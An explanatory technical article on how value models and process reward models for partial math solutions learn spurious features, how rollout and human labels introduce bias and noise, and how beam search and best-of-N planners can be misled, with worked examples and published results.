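# Spurious correlations in value estimates of partial reasoning, and how they mislead a planner

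## What a prefix value estimate is and how a planner uses it

Large language models usually solve a mathematics problem by writing out intermediate steps. An early mistake can spoil the steps that follow, so developers often add a second model that reads the unfinished solution and estimates how likely it is to end in a correct answer. A search procedure can then drop the weak partial solutions and use its compute on the promising ones. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model with this kind of step-by-step guidance roughly matched a 32-billion-parameter one on three mathematics datasets.

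The second model learns from a sample of successful and failed attempts. It can come to rely on features that accompany success in that sample but don't make success more likely, and a search procedure guided by those features will keep the wrong partial solutions. How this happens depends on exactly what the model estimates.

### The value of an unfinished solution

Partial reasoning is usually described in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of choices and delayed rewards. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) treats the prefix, meaning the problem and the steps written so far, as the current state and the next step as an action. The language model that writes the steps is the policy. It assigns probabilities to the possible next steps given any prefix. The chosen step is added to the end of the prefix, so the only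 randomness comes from sampling the policy. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and earlier steps earn no reward.

The prefix value follows from this:

V(prefix) = the probability that the policy reaches a correct final answer when it continues from the prefix.

Reinforcement learning normally defines value as the expected sum of future rewards. If the only reward comes at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no discount for delay, the value equals the probability of a correct answer, as Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) point out in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*. The value of a step, written Q(prefix, step), is the value of the longer prefix that includes it. The step's advantage, Q(prefix, step) − V(prefix), is how much the step raised or lowered the chance of success.

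The value of a prefix depends on the policy that will complete it. A strong model may almost always succeed from a half-finished derivation that a weak model would almost never complete correctly. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that even OpenAI's GPT-5 estimated the probability of success poorly when it was given too little information about the model that wrote the prefix. The prompt for the paper's own estimator includes the policy's size and recent average success rate.

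### Where the training labels come from

Nobody can compute V exactly, because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with their length. The common substitute is to have a model finish the prefix K times and check the final answers. Each completed attempt is called a rollout. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to turn the results into a label. The soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 if none does. If 6 of 8 rollouts reach the correct answer, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. If only one does, the soft label drops to 0.125 but the hard label is still 1. Both labels are noisy with so few rollouts.

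The completer, the model that writes the rollouts, need not be the policy that the scores will later guide. Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter completer and then ranked solutions from models of up to 70 billion parameters. As Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) stress in *SCAN*, the label then estimates the completer's chance of success rather than the policy's. Using it in a planner assumes that the two models tend to succeed from the same prefixes.

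Rollouts take a lot of compute. At 8 rollouts per step, a ten-step solution needs 80, and *Beyond the First Error* (2025) estimates that labelling about a million steps this way takes roughly 23,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) saves compute by using a binary search to find the first error. The search runs rollouts from the middle of a failed solution, moves to the later half if any rollout succeeds or the earlier half if none does, and repeats.

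Yu and colleagues avoid the extra rollouts. They sample complete solutions, mark each 1 or 0 by its final answer, and copy that mark onto every prefix of the solution, so even a sound opening gets a 0 if the solution fails. But they train the model to minimise squared error. If a prefix x occurs in several sampled solutions with marks y₁, y₂ and so on, the sum of (v − yᵢ)² is smallest when v is the average of the marks. That average is the share of sampled solutions through x that succeeded, which approaches V(x) as the sample grows.

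Long prefixes, however, almost never recur word for word, so the model is trained on only one outcome, 0 or 1, for most of them. It therefore has to average across different prefixes that resemble one another, which lets irrelevant features they share influence its estimates.

### Value models, critics and process reward models

Several kinds of model score a prefix, and the literature uses their names loosely. An outcome-supervised value model learns from the copied marks just described and predicts the probability of success. A critic predicts the same quantity during reinforcement learning, where the policy changes with every update and the critic must be trained to keep up. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to assign credit for the outcome to individual steps. *VinePPO* (2024) replaces the trained critic with estimates of intermediate states' values from fresh rollouts.

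A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, and the meaning of the score depends on the labels the PRM was trained on. A PRM that learns from rollouts is a value model. For example, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes its PRM's step scores as value estimates for the base model's own sampling policy.

Human labels give a PRM a different target. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked people to mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, a dataset known as PRM800K. The annotator judges the step itself, so the label isn't defined in terms of a policy. It can still depend on what could follow the step. Under the instructions that *AutoPRM* (2024) describes, annotators look for the first significant error, which may be incorrect reasoning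 or a step that puts the correct solution out of reach until someone revises it. Labels from other sources are only starting to appear. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets its labels from the proof-checking program Lean, but still lists human annotators and sampled continuations as the main sources of labels.

A step's probability of success does not always match its correctness. A wrong step can have a high value if the policy notices the error and repairs it, and *Beyond the First Error* warns that this is more common in models that reflect on their own work. A correct step can also have a low value, if it leads to a calculation that the policy cannot finish. Ding and colleagues found low labels on correct steps mainly in problems that the completer seldom solves.

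Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how much the choice of labels matters. They trained separate PRMs on rollout labels, a large language model's verdicts, and PRM800K. They tested each PRM on picking the best of 8 solutions and on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a solution. The ProcessBench F1 score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on fully correct ones.

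| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy, average (%) | ProcessBench F1, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The order reverses between the two tests. The best-of-8 column deserves little weight, since its scores span only one point and a plain majority vote among the 8 answers scored 66.2. The gap on ProcessBench is much larger. The cleaner comparison is between rollouts and judge, because they labelled the same solutions, while the human labels cover different ones. On olympiad problems, the rollout-trained PRM accepted only 41.3% of the fully correct solutions, against 87.3% for the PRM trained on human labels, which fits the account of correct steps with low values.

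Success probability looks like the better target for a planner that only needs the right final answer. Yu and colleagues argue for it in their paper on value models, and Setlur and colleagues add that a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach the answer. Someone who wants to rely on the reasoning itself, as with a proof, needs step correctness.

### How a planner uses the scores

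A planner is any procedure that uses prefix scores to choose which partial solutions to continue. Step-level beam search is the simplest one in wide use. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, run it in one of their set-ups with K = 64 candidates and b = 8 survivors:

1. Sample K first steps from the policy.
2. Score each of the K resulting prefixes.
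3. Keep the b prefixes with the highest scores and discard the others for good.
4. Sample K/b next steps from each survivor (here 8), which brings the number of candidates back to K.
5. Repeat from step 2 until all b solutions have reached a final answer or the search hits its step limit.

The search must then choose one answer. It can use the answer from the highest-scoring finished solution, or, as Snell and colleagues do, add up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and choose the answer with the largest total.

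Beam search compares steps that extend different prefixes, so much of the difference between their scores can come from the earlier text rather than the latest step. Setlur and colleagues give an example in which one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and another raises it by 0.20, yet beam search keeps the first because it started from a better prefix. With invented starting values, the first might go from 0.60 to 0.55 and the second from 0.30 to 0.50. Keeping the candidate at 0.55 is right if the scores are exact and the policy will finish the solution unaided. Setlur and colleagues object that a search that can keep only a few candidates then drops a partial solution that was improving.

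Best-of-N uses scores only after the policy has written N complete solutions. A scorer then ranks them, and the highest-ranked one is selected. An outcome reward model, which scores only finished solutions, is enough for this. With a PRM, the step scores must be combined into one. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, Wang and colleagues take the lowest, and Snell and colleagues use the score at the last step, which worked best of the rules they tried. A poor scorer can lead best-of-N to select the wrong solution, but it doesn't affect what the policy writes. In beam search it also limits what the policy can write, because the policy never continues a discarded prefix.

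Monte Carlo tree search, the best-known form of tree search, builds a tree of prefixes and can return to an earlier branching point when a continuation scores poorly, but it takes more computation. Snell and colleagues tested a simpler method called lookahead search. The policy extends each candidate by up to k steps, and the PRM's score for the extended prefix becomes the candidate's score. With k = 0 this is ordinary beam search, and with larger k it needs k + 1 times as many samples. Scores closer to the end of a solution should be more accurate, but a stronger search also exploits the PRM's mistakes more thoroughly.

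### What makes a feature spurious

A learned approximation of V can mislead a planner because it has to infer V from features of the text. Exact prefix values could not mislead the planner about its policy's chances, since by definition the policy reaches a correct answer more often from a prefix with a higher V.

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, gives the statistical definition of a spurious correlation, in which two variables appear related but the relationship is coincidental or caused by an outside variable. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives a test, which is to change one variable and see whether the other changes. Tides and night-time light vary together, but altering the tide would not brighten the night, because the phase of the moon affects both. One can run the same test on a prefix by editing the text, running the policy again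 and counting the correct answers.

This definition is too broad for planning because it also covers good non-causal evidence. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), a study of image classifiers, observes that not every such feature is harmful and that people rely on context too. A planner needs a finer division.

Some features of a prefix cause success. For example, adding a substitution that turns an awkward equation into a linear one makes the policy more likely to reach the right answer.

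Other features are symptoms, which predict success for this policy because they share a cause with it. Suppose two prefixes of one problem, A and B, have values of 0.8 and 0.2, and the policy writes "clearly" in 90% of its next steps from A and 30% of those from B. The word itself has no effect on the outcome. In a sample with equal numbers from each prefix, steps with the word lead to success 65% of the time and steps without it 27.5% of the time. A monitor could therefore usefully ask for human help whenever the word is missing. But the word doesn't help a planner choose among next steps from A, because they all start from the same prefix. A score that rewards the word could even rank a step that lowers the value to 0.75 above one that raises it to 0.85, if only the first contains "clearly". In the terms used earlier, the symptom gives information about V(prefix), which all the candidates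 share, but not about the advantage of a step. Setlur and colleagues give a similar case, in which a strong policy can succeed both before and after restating the question, so the restatement gets a high Q without contributing anything.

A third group of features predicts success across problems but not among attempts at the same problem. Easy problems tend to have short solutions, so in a sample of mixed difficulty, shorter solutions are more often correct. But among attempts at one hard problem, the shortest may have skipped a case. Such features can mislead the planner when they differ between candidates, as length, tone and layout do. A feature that all candidates share, such as the problem's topic, cannot by itself separate one candidate from another.

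For a planner, a spurious feature is thus a property of the prefix that predicts success in the training sample but does not help to choose between continuations of the same problem. This definition is stricter than the common intuition, described in *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), that spurious features are useful in the training data but unreliable in general. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the choice the planner faces. "Clearly" helps to choose between A and B but is spurious for choosing the next step from A. The distinction between spurious features and causes can also be unclear, because the policy conditions on its own text, so deleting an expression of doubt may change what it generates next.

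## How sampled data makes irrelevant features predict success

A policy writes differently on easy and hard problems, so any stylistic habit that is more common on easy problems will correlate with success, even if it contributes nothing. An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be.

### A feature that marks easy problems

Suppose half of the training problems are easy and half are hard. The policy solves 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Let F be the feature that a prefix begins with calculation rather than a plan. F appears in 80% of prefixes on easy problems and 20% on hard ones. Assume for now that F has no effect on success, so the success rates are 90% and 20% with or without it.

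Half of all prefixes then have F, and 80% of those come from easy problems. Among the prefixes without F, only 20% do. This gives:

P(success | F) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

P(success | no F) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34

The success rates of prefixes with and without F thus differ by 42 percentage points, although F has no effect on success. A larger sample would only make the estimate of this gap more precise. Training also favours using F, because doing so lowers the error. Predicting the overall success rate of 0.55 for every prefix gives an average squared error of 0.248, while predicting 0.76 or 0.34 according to F gives 0.203.

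Step number behaves a little like F in real data. In the benchmark that accompanies *VisualPRM* (2025), a process reward model for reasoning about images, errors are rarer in the first three steps and then become more common as the step number grows. The paper's explanation is that problems that need more steps tend to be harder. This cue can mislead a tree search that compares prefixes of different depths, but not beam search, which compares candidates at the same step.

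### More candidates, worse results

As long as F has no effect, a planner that prefers it neither gains nor loses. Now suppose that skipping the plan hurts on hard problems, so that prefixes with F succeed 10% of the time and prefixes without F succeed 22.5% of the time. The average success rate on hard problems is still 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.225 = 0.20. F still looks good in the pooled sample, where prefixes with F succeed 74% of the time and prefixes without it succeed 36% of the time.

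Let a planner sample N candidate prefixes on a hard problem and keep one with F whenever it finds one. The chance that no candidate has F is 0.8^N, so the planner's success rate is:

0.10 × (1 − 0.8^N) + 0.225 × 0.8^N

| Candidates | Chance that at least one has F | Success rate on a hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random choice) | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 18% |
| 8 | 83% | 12% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 10% |

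Extra compute makes the planner more likely to find a candidate that it wrongly ranks above better ones. A test on the full mixture of problems would understate the resulting loss of accuracy, because easy problems are unaffected. With 32 candidates, accuracy on hard problems halves, but overall accuracy falls only from 55% to 50%.

The harm F does barely shows in the training error. A model with no information about difficulty lowers its squared error by 0.036 if it learns to reward F. A model with exact information about difficulty lowers its squared error by only 0.00125 if it learns to penalize F. In this example, the incentive to learn the wrong preference is about 29 times as strong as the incentive to learn the right one.

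### Difficulty in the question and in the solution

Difficulty is informative about the prefix value, so a value model should use it. Whether this misleads a planner depends on whether the model infers difficulty from the question or from the solution. Suppose the score is the sum of one part that depends on the question and another that depends on the solution. The question's part is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect their ranking. It matters only when a planner compares scores across problems or against a fixed cutoff, for instance to decide which problem should get more samples, and it helps in those cases. F differs between candidates, so its contribution to the score affects which one the planner keeps.

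A model that could judge a problem's difficulty perfectly from the question would not reward F, but its judgment has to be very accurate before this happens. Suppose the question alone makes the model 80% sure that a problem is hard. Seeing F then raises the chance that the problem is easy from 20% to 50%, and not seeing it lowers that chance to about 6%. The best predictions of success are 0.50 with F and 0.26 without, so the model still scores the harmful feature much higher. The prediction without F becomes the higher one only when the question alone makes the model about 95% sure that the problem is hard. Many problems look easy until someone tries to solve them, and a critic that reads the text in a single pass may not be able to do the work needed to recognize that they are hard.

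### FuzzyBear

Difficulty is a confounder in this example, a variable that influences both the feature and the outcome. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka et al., 2020) analyses how confounders affect planning in agents that learn a model of their environment and use it to predict the results of actions. Modelling every observation takes a lot of computation, so developers often use a partial model, which predicts rewards from the actions while leaving out some or all of the observations in between.

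In FuzzyBear, their smallest example, an agent visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. The agent sees which bear it has met, then either hugs the bear or runs away. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. The partial model predicts the reward from the two actions, such as "visit, hug", and its input doesn't include which bear the agent met.

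Write b for the bear, r for the reward and π for the policy that produced the training data. The model learns the observational probability:

p(r | visit, hug) = Σ_b p(b | visit, hug) × p(r | b, hug)

where p(b | visit, hug) = p(b | visit) × π(hug | b) / Σ_b′ p(b′ | visit) × π(hug | b′)

The second line is where the policy gets in. If the agent mostly hugs teddies, a hug in the data is evidence that the bear was a teddy. A planner that wants to know what will happen if it decides on a hug in advance needs the interventional probability instead:

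p(r | do(visit), do(hug)) = Σ_b p(b | visit) × p(r | b, hug)

Here do() means that the planner sets the action regardless of the bear, so each type of bear keeps its original probability of 0.5. Suppose the agent in the data chose the right action for the bear 90% of the time. The observational formula then gives a hug an expected reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85, while the interventional formula gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. Rezende and colleagues also describe a medical version of the mistake, in which a model learns from patient records that leaving hospital makes people healthier.

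The error lowers the agent's reward when the agent has a better alternative. In AvoidFuzzyBear, the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6. It should do so, because even an agent that always reacts correctly to the bear earns only 0.5 on average in the forest. A planner that estimates the forest's value at 0.85 will choose the forest instead.

In one of several tests of this, Rezende and colleagues generated 500 random policies for FuzzyBear and calculated exactly what a perfectly trained model would learn from each policy's data. The better the policy, the more unrealistically optimistic the partial model's predictions were. Because the calculation was exact, neither a small sample nor poor training can explain the result.

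They then trained models on AvoidFuzzyBear and used them for expectimax search, which takes the maximum over the agent's choices and the average over chance events. With the confounded model, the search consistently chose the forest at depths of 3 or more, which are deep enough to include the choice made after meeting the bear. In another experiment, they trained a new policy entirely inside the model, using data from an agent that acted correctly in the forest 90% of the time. With the confounded model, the policy's predicted reward was above 0.6, but its actual reward was lower.

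Monte Carlo tree search in the style of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, was less affected. The agent chooses its opening action before it meets the bear, so the value estimate after that action is correct, and the search averages it with the estimates from deeper in the tree. The deeper estimates outweigh the correct one only after many simulations. MuZero's learned policy also steers the search away from branches the policy would rarely take. Even so, on MiniPacman, a small random version of the arcade game, planning with the confounded model earned clearly less reward than planning with the corrected one under both kinds of search, though all the models had learned from the same policy's data.

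The correction is to give the model a variable that carries the influence of the hidden information on the action. Rezende and colleagues used the action that the agent intended before random exploration sometimes replaced it. If z is that intention, x the action and y the outcome, then:

p(y | do(x)) = Σ_z p(z) × p(y | z, x)

This works only if every action sometimes occurs with every intention. If an agent never hugs a grizzly, for example, there is no data on what would happen if it did.

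### What the value model sees

A language model's written solution differs from the forest in a helpful way. The policy chooses its next step from the prefix, and the value model can read the same prefix. Let u stand for anything else that might affect success. The observed success rate after a step is:

P(success | prefix, step) = Σ_u p(u | prefix, step) × P(success | prefix, step, u)

The policy samples the step from the prefix alone, so the step gives no further information about u, and p(u | prefix, step) equals p(u | prefix). The observational and interventional formulas are therefore equal. After a given prefix, a step has the same chance of success whether the planner selects it or the policy samples it. Rezende and colleagues similarly find that models that take in every observation stay correct under any policy.

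F can still mislead a value model that has the whole text, because the equality holds for the full prefix and not for a few features of it. A model that reduces the prefix to F and a rough estimate of difficulty has much the same problem as the partial model in the forest. More data and a better model can fix the problem here, but when the confounder is missing from the input, no amount of data of the same kind will fix it in general.

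The data can also fail to separate two features that the model detects equally well. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes a related effect, policy confounding, in which an agent that keeps to certain trajectories can learn correlations that hold only on those trajectories. *Breaking Habits* (2025) explains that the policy creates these correlations because it influences both what the agent has observed and what it will observe next. Suppose a policy writes "both sides agree" almost exclusively after sound algebra. A value model can then score the policy's usual solutions by that line instead of the algebra and lose almost no accuracy. A planner that samples widely and keeps the highest-scoring solutions will find the exceptions, where the line follows unsound algebra.

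The original problem returns when the policy has information that the value model lacks. Suppose the policy runs a program to check an intermediate result, and the value model reads the reasoning but not the program's output. The check passes half the time. After a pass, the policy goes straight to the final answer 90% of the time and redoes the calculation 10% of the time, and the answer is correct either way. After a failure, it goes straight to the final answer only 10% of the time, and that answer is wrong. The other 90% of the time it redoes the calculation, which leads to a correct answer in 60% of those cases.

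With these invented figures, the value model learns a score of 0.90 for going straight to the answer and 0.64 for redoing the calculation. Both scores accurately reflect how often the policy succeeds when it makes the choice itself. When the check has failed, the policy without a planner redoes the calculation 90% of the time and succeeds in 54% of cases. A planner with eight candidate next steps has a 57% chance of finding at least one that goes straight to the answer, and it picks that step because it scores higher. This lowers the success rate to 26%.

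Truncation can do the same. If a solution is too long for the value model's input and its opening is cut off, the lost text may still have influenced what the policy wrote later. A summary has the same defect whenever it omits something the policy used. In principle, the developer can easily check for this, since they know what each model receives.

### Sampling error in rollout labels

The calculations so far used exact success rates, but actual training labels come from a handful of rollouts. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats the prefix value as a hidden quantity that the rollouts sample. Eight rollouts is a common choice. Zhang and colleagues used eight in 2025, as does *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) for a model that writes software tests.

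Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, note that the number of successful rollouts follows a binomial distribution. The share of K rollouts that succeed is right on average, with a standard deviation of:

√(V × (1 − V) / K)

For V = 0.5 and K = 8, the label's standard error is √(0.25 / 8) = 0.177, or about 18 percentage points. Halving it takes 32 rollouts. If two prefixes have values of 0.5 and 0.6 and each gets eight rollouts, the lower-value prefix gets the higher label about 25% of the time, and the labels tie about 18% of the time.

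Sun and colleagues conclude that the error in these labels comes mainly from variance rather than bias. That holds for the model that generates the rollouts, but extra rollouts won't make the labels fit a different policy.

Rules that compare neighbouring steps are especially sensitive to sampling noise. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* divides a step's success rate by that of the preceding prefix and marks the step as positive if the ratio reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and eight rollouts, a positive label requires at least as many successes as the prefix had, since even a drop from eight to seven gives a ratio of 0.875. If a step leaves the true value unchanged at 0.5 and the two sets of rollouts are independent, it gets a negative label about 40% of the time by chance.

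Random error of this kind is unrelated to F, so it doesn't create a spurious correlation by itself, but it hides the evidence against one. In the worked example, F does 12.5 points of harm on hard problems, about the size of the error in a single label there (11 to 15 points). The misleading gap between easy and hard problems is three times as large and is easy to see. Averaging over enough prefixes removes the noise, but only if the model groups prefixes from problems of similar difficulty.

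Hard labels, which count a prefix as good if any rollout succeeds, also discard information. With eight rollouts, a prefix with a value of 0.5 gets a positive label 99.6% of the time, almost as often as one with a value of 0.9. Yet Zhang and colleagues got their best results with this rule. When they gradually raised the number of successes required from one to eight, the average F1 score on ProcessBench fell from 40.2 to 29.5, and best-of-8 accuracy fell from 65.5% to 64.4%.

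Problem difficulty may explain part of that decline. Under the lenient rule, a correct step with a value of 0.9 on an easy problem gets a positive label 100% of the time, and a correct step with a value of 0.2 on a hard problem gets one 83% of the time. Under the strict rule, those rates fall to 43% and nearly zero, so the label mostly measures how hard the problem is.

Ding and colleagues measured how label errors vary with difficulty. They had four open models complete each of the 3,400 human-annotated solutions in ProcessBench eight times from every step, then compared the first error implied by these completions with the one that people had marked. They also sampled 16 new solutions per problem to estimate how often each model could solve it. Correct steps received low labels in problems that a model seldom solved. For the stronger Qwen model, labels that placed the first error too late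 were concentrated in problems that it usually solved, possibly because it could repair mistakes in the solutions it was completing.

These errors therefore don't cancel out across a dataset. A PRM that is supposed to judge steps can fit such labels better by rating steps highly when the problem looks easy, and F would help it do so.

### Flawed steps that reach the right answer

A rollout counts as a success if its final answer matches the reference, even if the reasoning is faulty. Zhang and colleagues sampled solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, randomly selected some with correct answers, and had people check every step. They found at least one error in 5.1% of the selected solutions on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 11.9% on the harder MATH dataset. The share was 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH, which contain competition problems.

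*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats the high label on a mistake that the policy later corrects as a false positive, though the label may accurately estimate the prefix's value. Even if it does, it pairs faulty algebra with success in the model's training data. The mistake was harmless because the policy could recover from it, but the text of the step may not show that ability. A weaker policy that writes the same step will get the same high score.

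Zhang and colleagues also tested whether PRMs detect these cases, using ProcessBench solutions with a correct answer and a wrong step. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the public Math-Shepherd rollout data located the error in 9.6% of the MATH cases, 4.3% of those from OlympiadBench and 1.2% of those from Omni-MATH. The same model fine-tuned on human labels from PRM800K located it in 50.0%, 31.7% and 28.2%. The two datasets contain different solutions, so the labels may not account for the whole gap. The gap was much smaller between PRMs trained on the same solutions. One trained on the team's own rollout labels averaged 22.2%, and one trained on a language model's judgments averaged 26.2%.

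Zhang and colleagues kept only the samples where the rollout labels and the language model's verdicts placed the first error at the same step, or where both found no error. This left about 40% of the data. In a larger run of 3 million samples, hard and soft labels both produced a ProcessBench score of 40.2 before this filtering. After filtering, hard labels produced a score of 66.5 and soft labels 49.3. ProcessBench measures how well a model judges correctness, so these scores don't show that hard labels are better for estimating the chance of success.

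Zhang and colleagues also found that, for four publicly available PRMs, the lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. They take this as a sign that the models judge the answer and neglect the reasoning. But an exact value estimate would often be lowest there too, because the chance of success is zero once a wrong answer is written and usually higher before that. A low final score is therefore a fault in a model that should judge each step, but may not be one in a value model.

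### More correct steps than correct solutions

Human labels avoid the sampling error of rollouts, but they are imbalanced. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) count the labels in PRM800K in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* and find that 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of complete solutions are. These figures are compatible because one wrong step is enough to make a solution incorrect, and most of its other steps can be sound. If each step independently had a 73.1% chance of being correct, about 15% of six-step solutions would contain no errors.

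Agrawal and colleagues argue that this imbalance makes PRMs score steps too highly. Training usually treats each step as a separate classification and penalises the model for assigning a low probability to the true label. A model that cannot distinguish right steps from wrong ones minimises its average penalty by predicting the overall rate of correct steps, 0.731. The odds therefore start at 2.7 to 1 in favour of "correct", and the score falls below one half only if the text provides stronger evidence that the step is wrong. A plausible wrong step often doesn't provide that evidence because it is written in the same style as thousands of correct ones.

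Existing models show the pattern on PRMBench, a test of step-level judgments. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the model that Zhang and colleagues released, recognises 95.4% of the correct steps but only 30.7% of the wrong ones. For ReasonEval-7B, the figures are 95.5% and 21.2%. This is weak evidence about the cause, because Zhang and colleagues trained their model on filtered rollout labels, so the imbalance in PRM800K cannot be directly responsible for its errors. GenPRM-7B, which writes a critique before its verdict, shows the opposite pattern, recognising 52.3% of the correct steps and 73.9% of the wrong ones.

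The effect on a planner also depends on how it uses the scores. A higher base rate of correct steps in the training data multiplies every candidate's odds by the same factor, so their order stays the same. This alone can mislead a planner that accepts any step above a cutoff, but not one that keeps the highest-scoring candidates. The imbalance changes the ranking only if it affects what the model learns about the text. This could happen because wrong steps are scarcer, and a model trained on few of them may rely on fluency and familiar phrasing to recognise a good step.

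## Detecting reliance on surface features by editing the text

A value model that relies on fluency or length can look accurate on sampled solutions. To expose the reliance, a researcher can change the feature in a piece of text, leave everything else as it was, and score both versions. The two versions share a problem and its difficulty, so only the edit can explain a difference in score:

ΔR = R(edited text) − R(original text)

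Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, expect a sound process reward model's score to barely change (ΔR close to zero) when an edit changes only the style, and to fall sharply (a strongly negative ΔR) when an edit breaks the logic. A model has to pass both tests, because one that scored every text 0.7 would pass the style test even though its score wouldn't fall when the logic broke.

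### Removing or replacing the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested four reward models. Two were PRMs from the Skywork-o1 series, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The other two were 8-billion-parameter models built on Llama 3.1, one a PRM and the other an outcome reward model (ORM). In some inputs they deleted the question, swapped it for another problem's question, or replaced its numbers with random ones. In others they deleted the first half of the solution steps, the last half, or everything except the final answer.

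The smaller Skywork model scored 32 solutions per problem, and the plots show the size of each change in score, |ΔR|. Deleting the question generally changed the scores least, swapping it had a moderate effect, and changing its numbers had the largest effect, especially on GSM8K. The plots don't show whether the scores rose or fell, which matters because a correct solution becomes wrong when the numbers in the question change, so its score should fall sharply.

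The effect on selection is easier to interpret. Xu and colleagues used each model to choose the best of N solutions from the edited inputs, then checked the chosen answers on four mathematics benchmarks. The Skywork models chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, and the Llama models chose among 8 from a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy. The table shows average accuracy in percent, recalculated from the four benchmark scores because two of the printed averages for the larger Skywork model don't match them.

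| Text given to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama ORM | Llama PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question deleted | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of steps deleted | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Last half of steps deleted | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Question swapped | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |
| No selection (one sample) | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

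Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent and make little use of the problem statement. The Skywork results with the question deleted seem to support this, but selecting solutions with those models gained only two or three points even when the question was present. Selecting with the Llama models gained about 10 and 8 points, and deleting the question removed roughly a quarter of that gain. A solution also tends to repeat the quantities it uses, so deleting the question doesn't remove all the information about the problem. For many school word problems, a reader could find an arithmetic slip in the solution without having seen the question.

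Swapping the question for a different one is a better test of whether the model uses it, because a model that ignored the question would choose just as well with the wrong one. With the wrong question, the Llama models did slightly worse than a single random sample, and the larger Skywork model lost almost all of its gain, so these three models clearly use the question when they have one. The smallest model kept about half of its gain.

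The results for shortened solutions are weaker evidence of reliance on surface features. Cutting the last half of the steps removes the final answer and turns a finished solution into a prefix with an uncertain outcome, so even an accurate estimate of success should change.

### Training on less of the text

Deleting text gives a trained model an input unlike anything in its training data, so a strange score may only reflect the strange input. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, avoided this by training a separate reward model for each kind of input. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote each step in two parts, first describing in words what to do next, then writing the mathematical expression that does it. Ma and colleagues estimated the value of steps with Monte Carlo tree search and trained each reward model to prefer the higher-valued of two steps, using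 only pairs whose values differed by more than 0.7. They built one set of reward models on DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base and another on Qwen2-7B.

Each reward model then guided a greedy search, which samples five candidates for the next step and keeps the one with the highest score. The table gives the accuracy of the final answers in percent.

| Input to the reward model | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH | Qwen2, GSM8K | Qwen2, MATH |
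|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 78.5 | 31.2 | 78.5 | 31.2 |
| Descriptions and expressions | 86.2 | 38.6 | 82.9 | 35.6 |
| Expressions only | 85.8 | 39.6 | 83.8 | 35.1 |
| Newest expression only | 82.1 | 37.5 | 81.7 | 33.1 |
| Steps so far and the next description | 79.4 | 31.0 | 81.7 | 31.4 |

Leaving out the descriptions made no significant difference in any of the four comparisons, with p-values between 0.44 and 0.89. A reward model can therefore do without them. But a model trained on the full text could still base part of its score on their phrasing while reaching the same accuracy. Testing this would require editing the descriptions and scoring the edited versions with the full-text model.

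The results for the newest expression are more concerning. On MATH, the DeepSeek-based model that saw only this expression gained 6.3 points, against 8.5 for the model that saw all the expressions. The model that saw only the newest expression could not check whether it followed from the earlier steps. Most of the gain must have come from information in a single line, which could be correct arithmetic or just a resemblance to steps that usually succeed.

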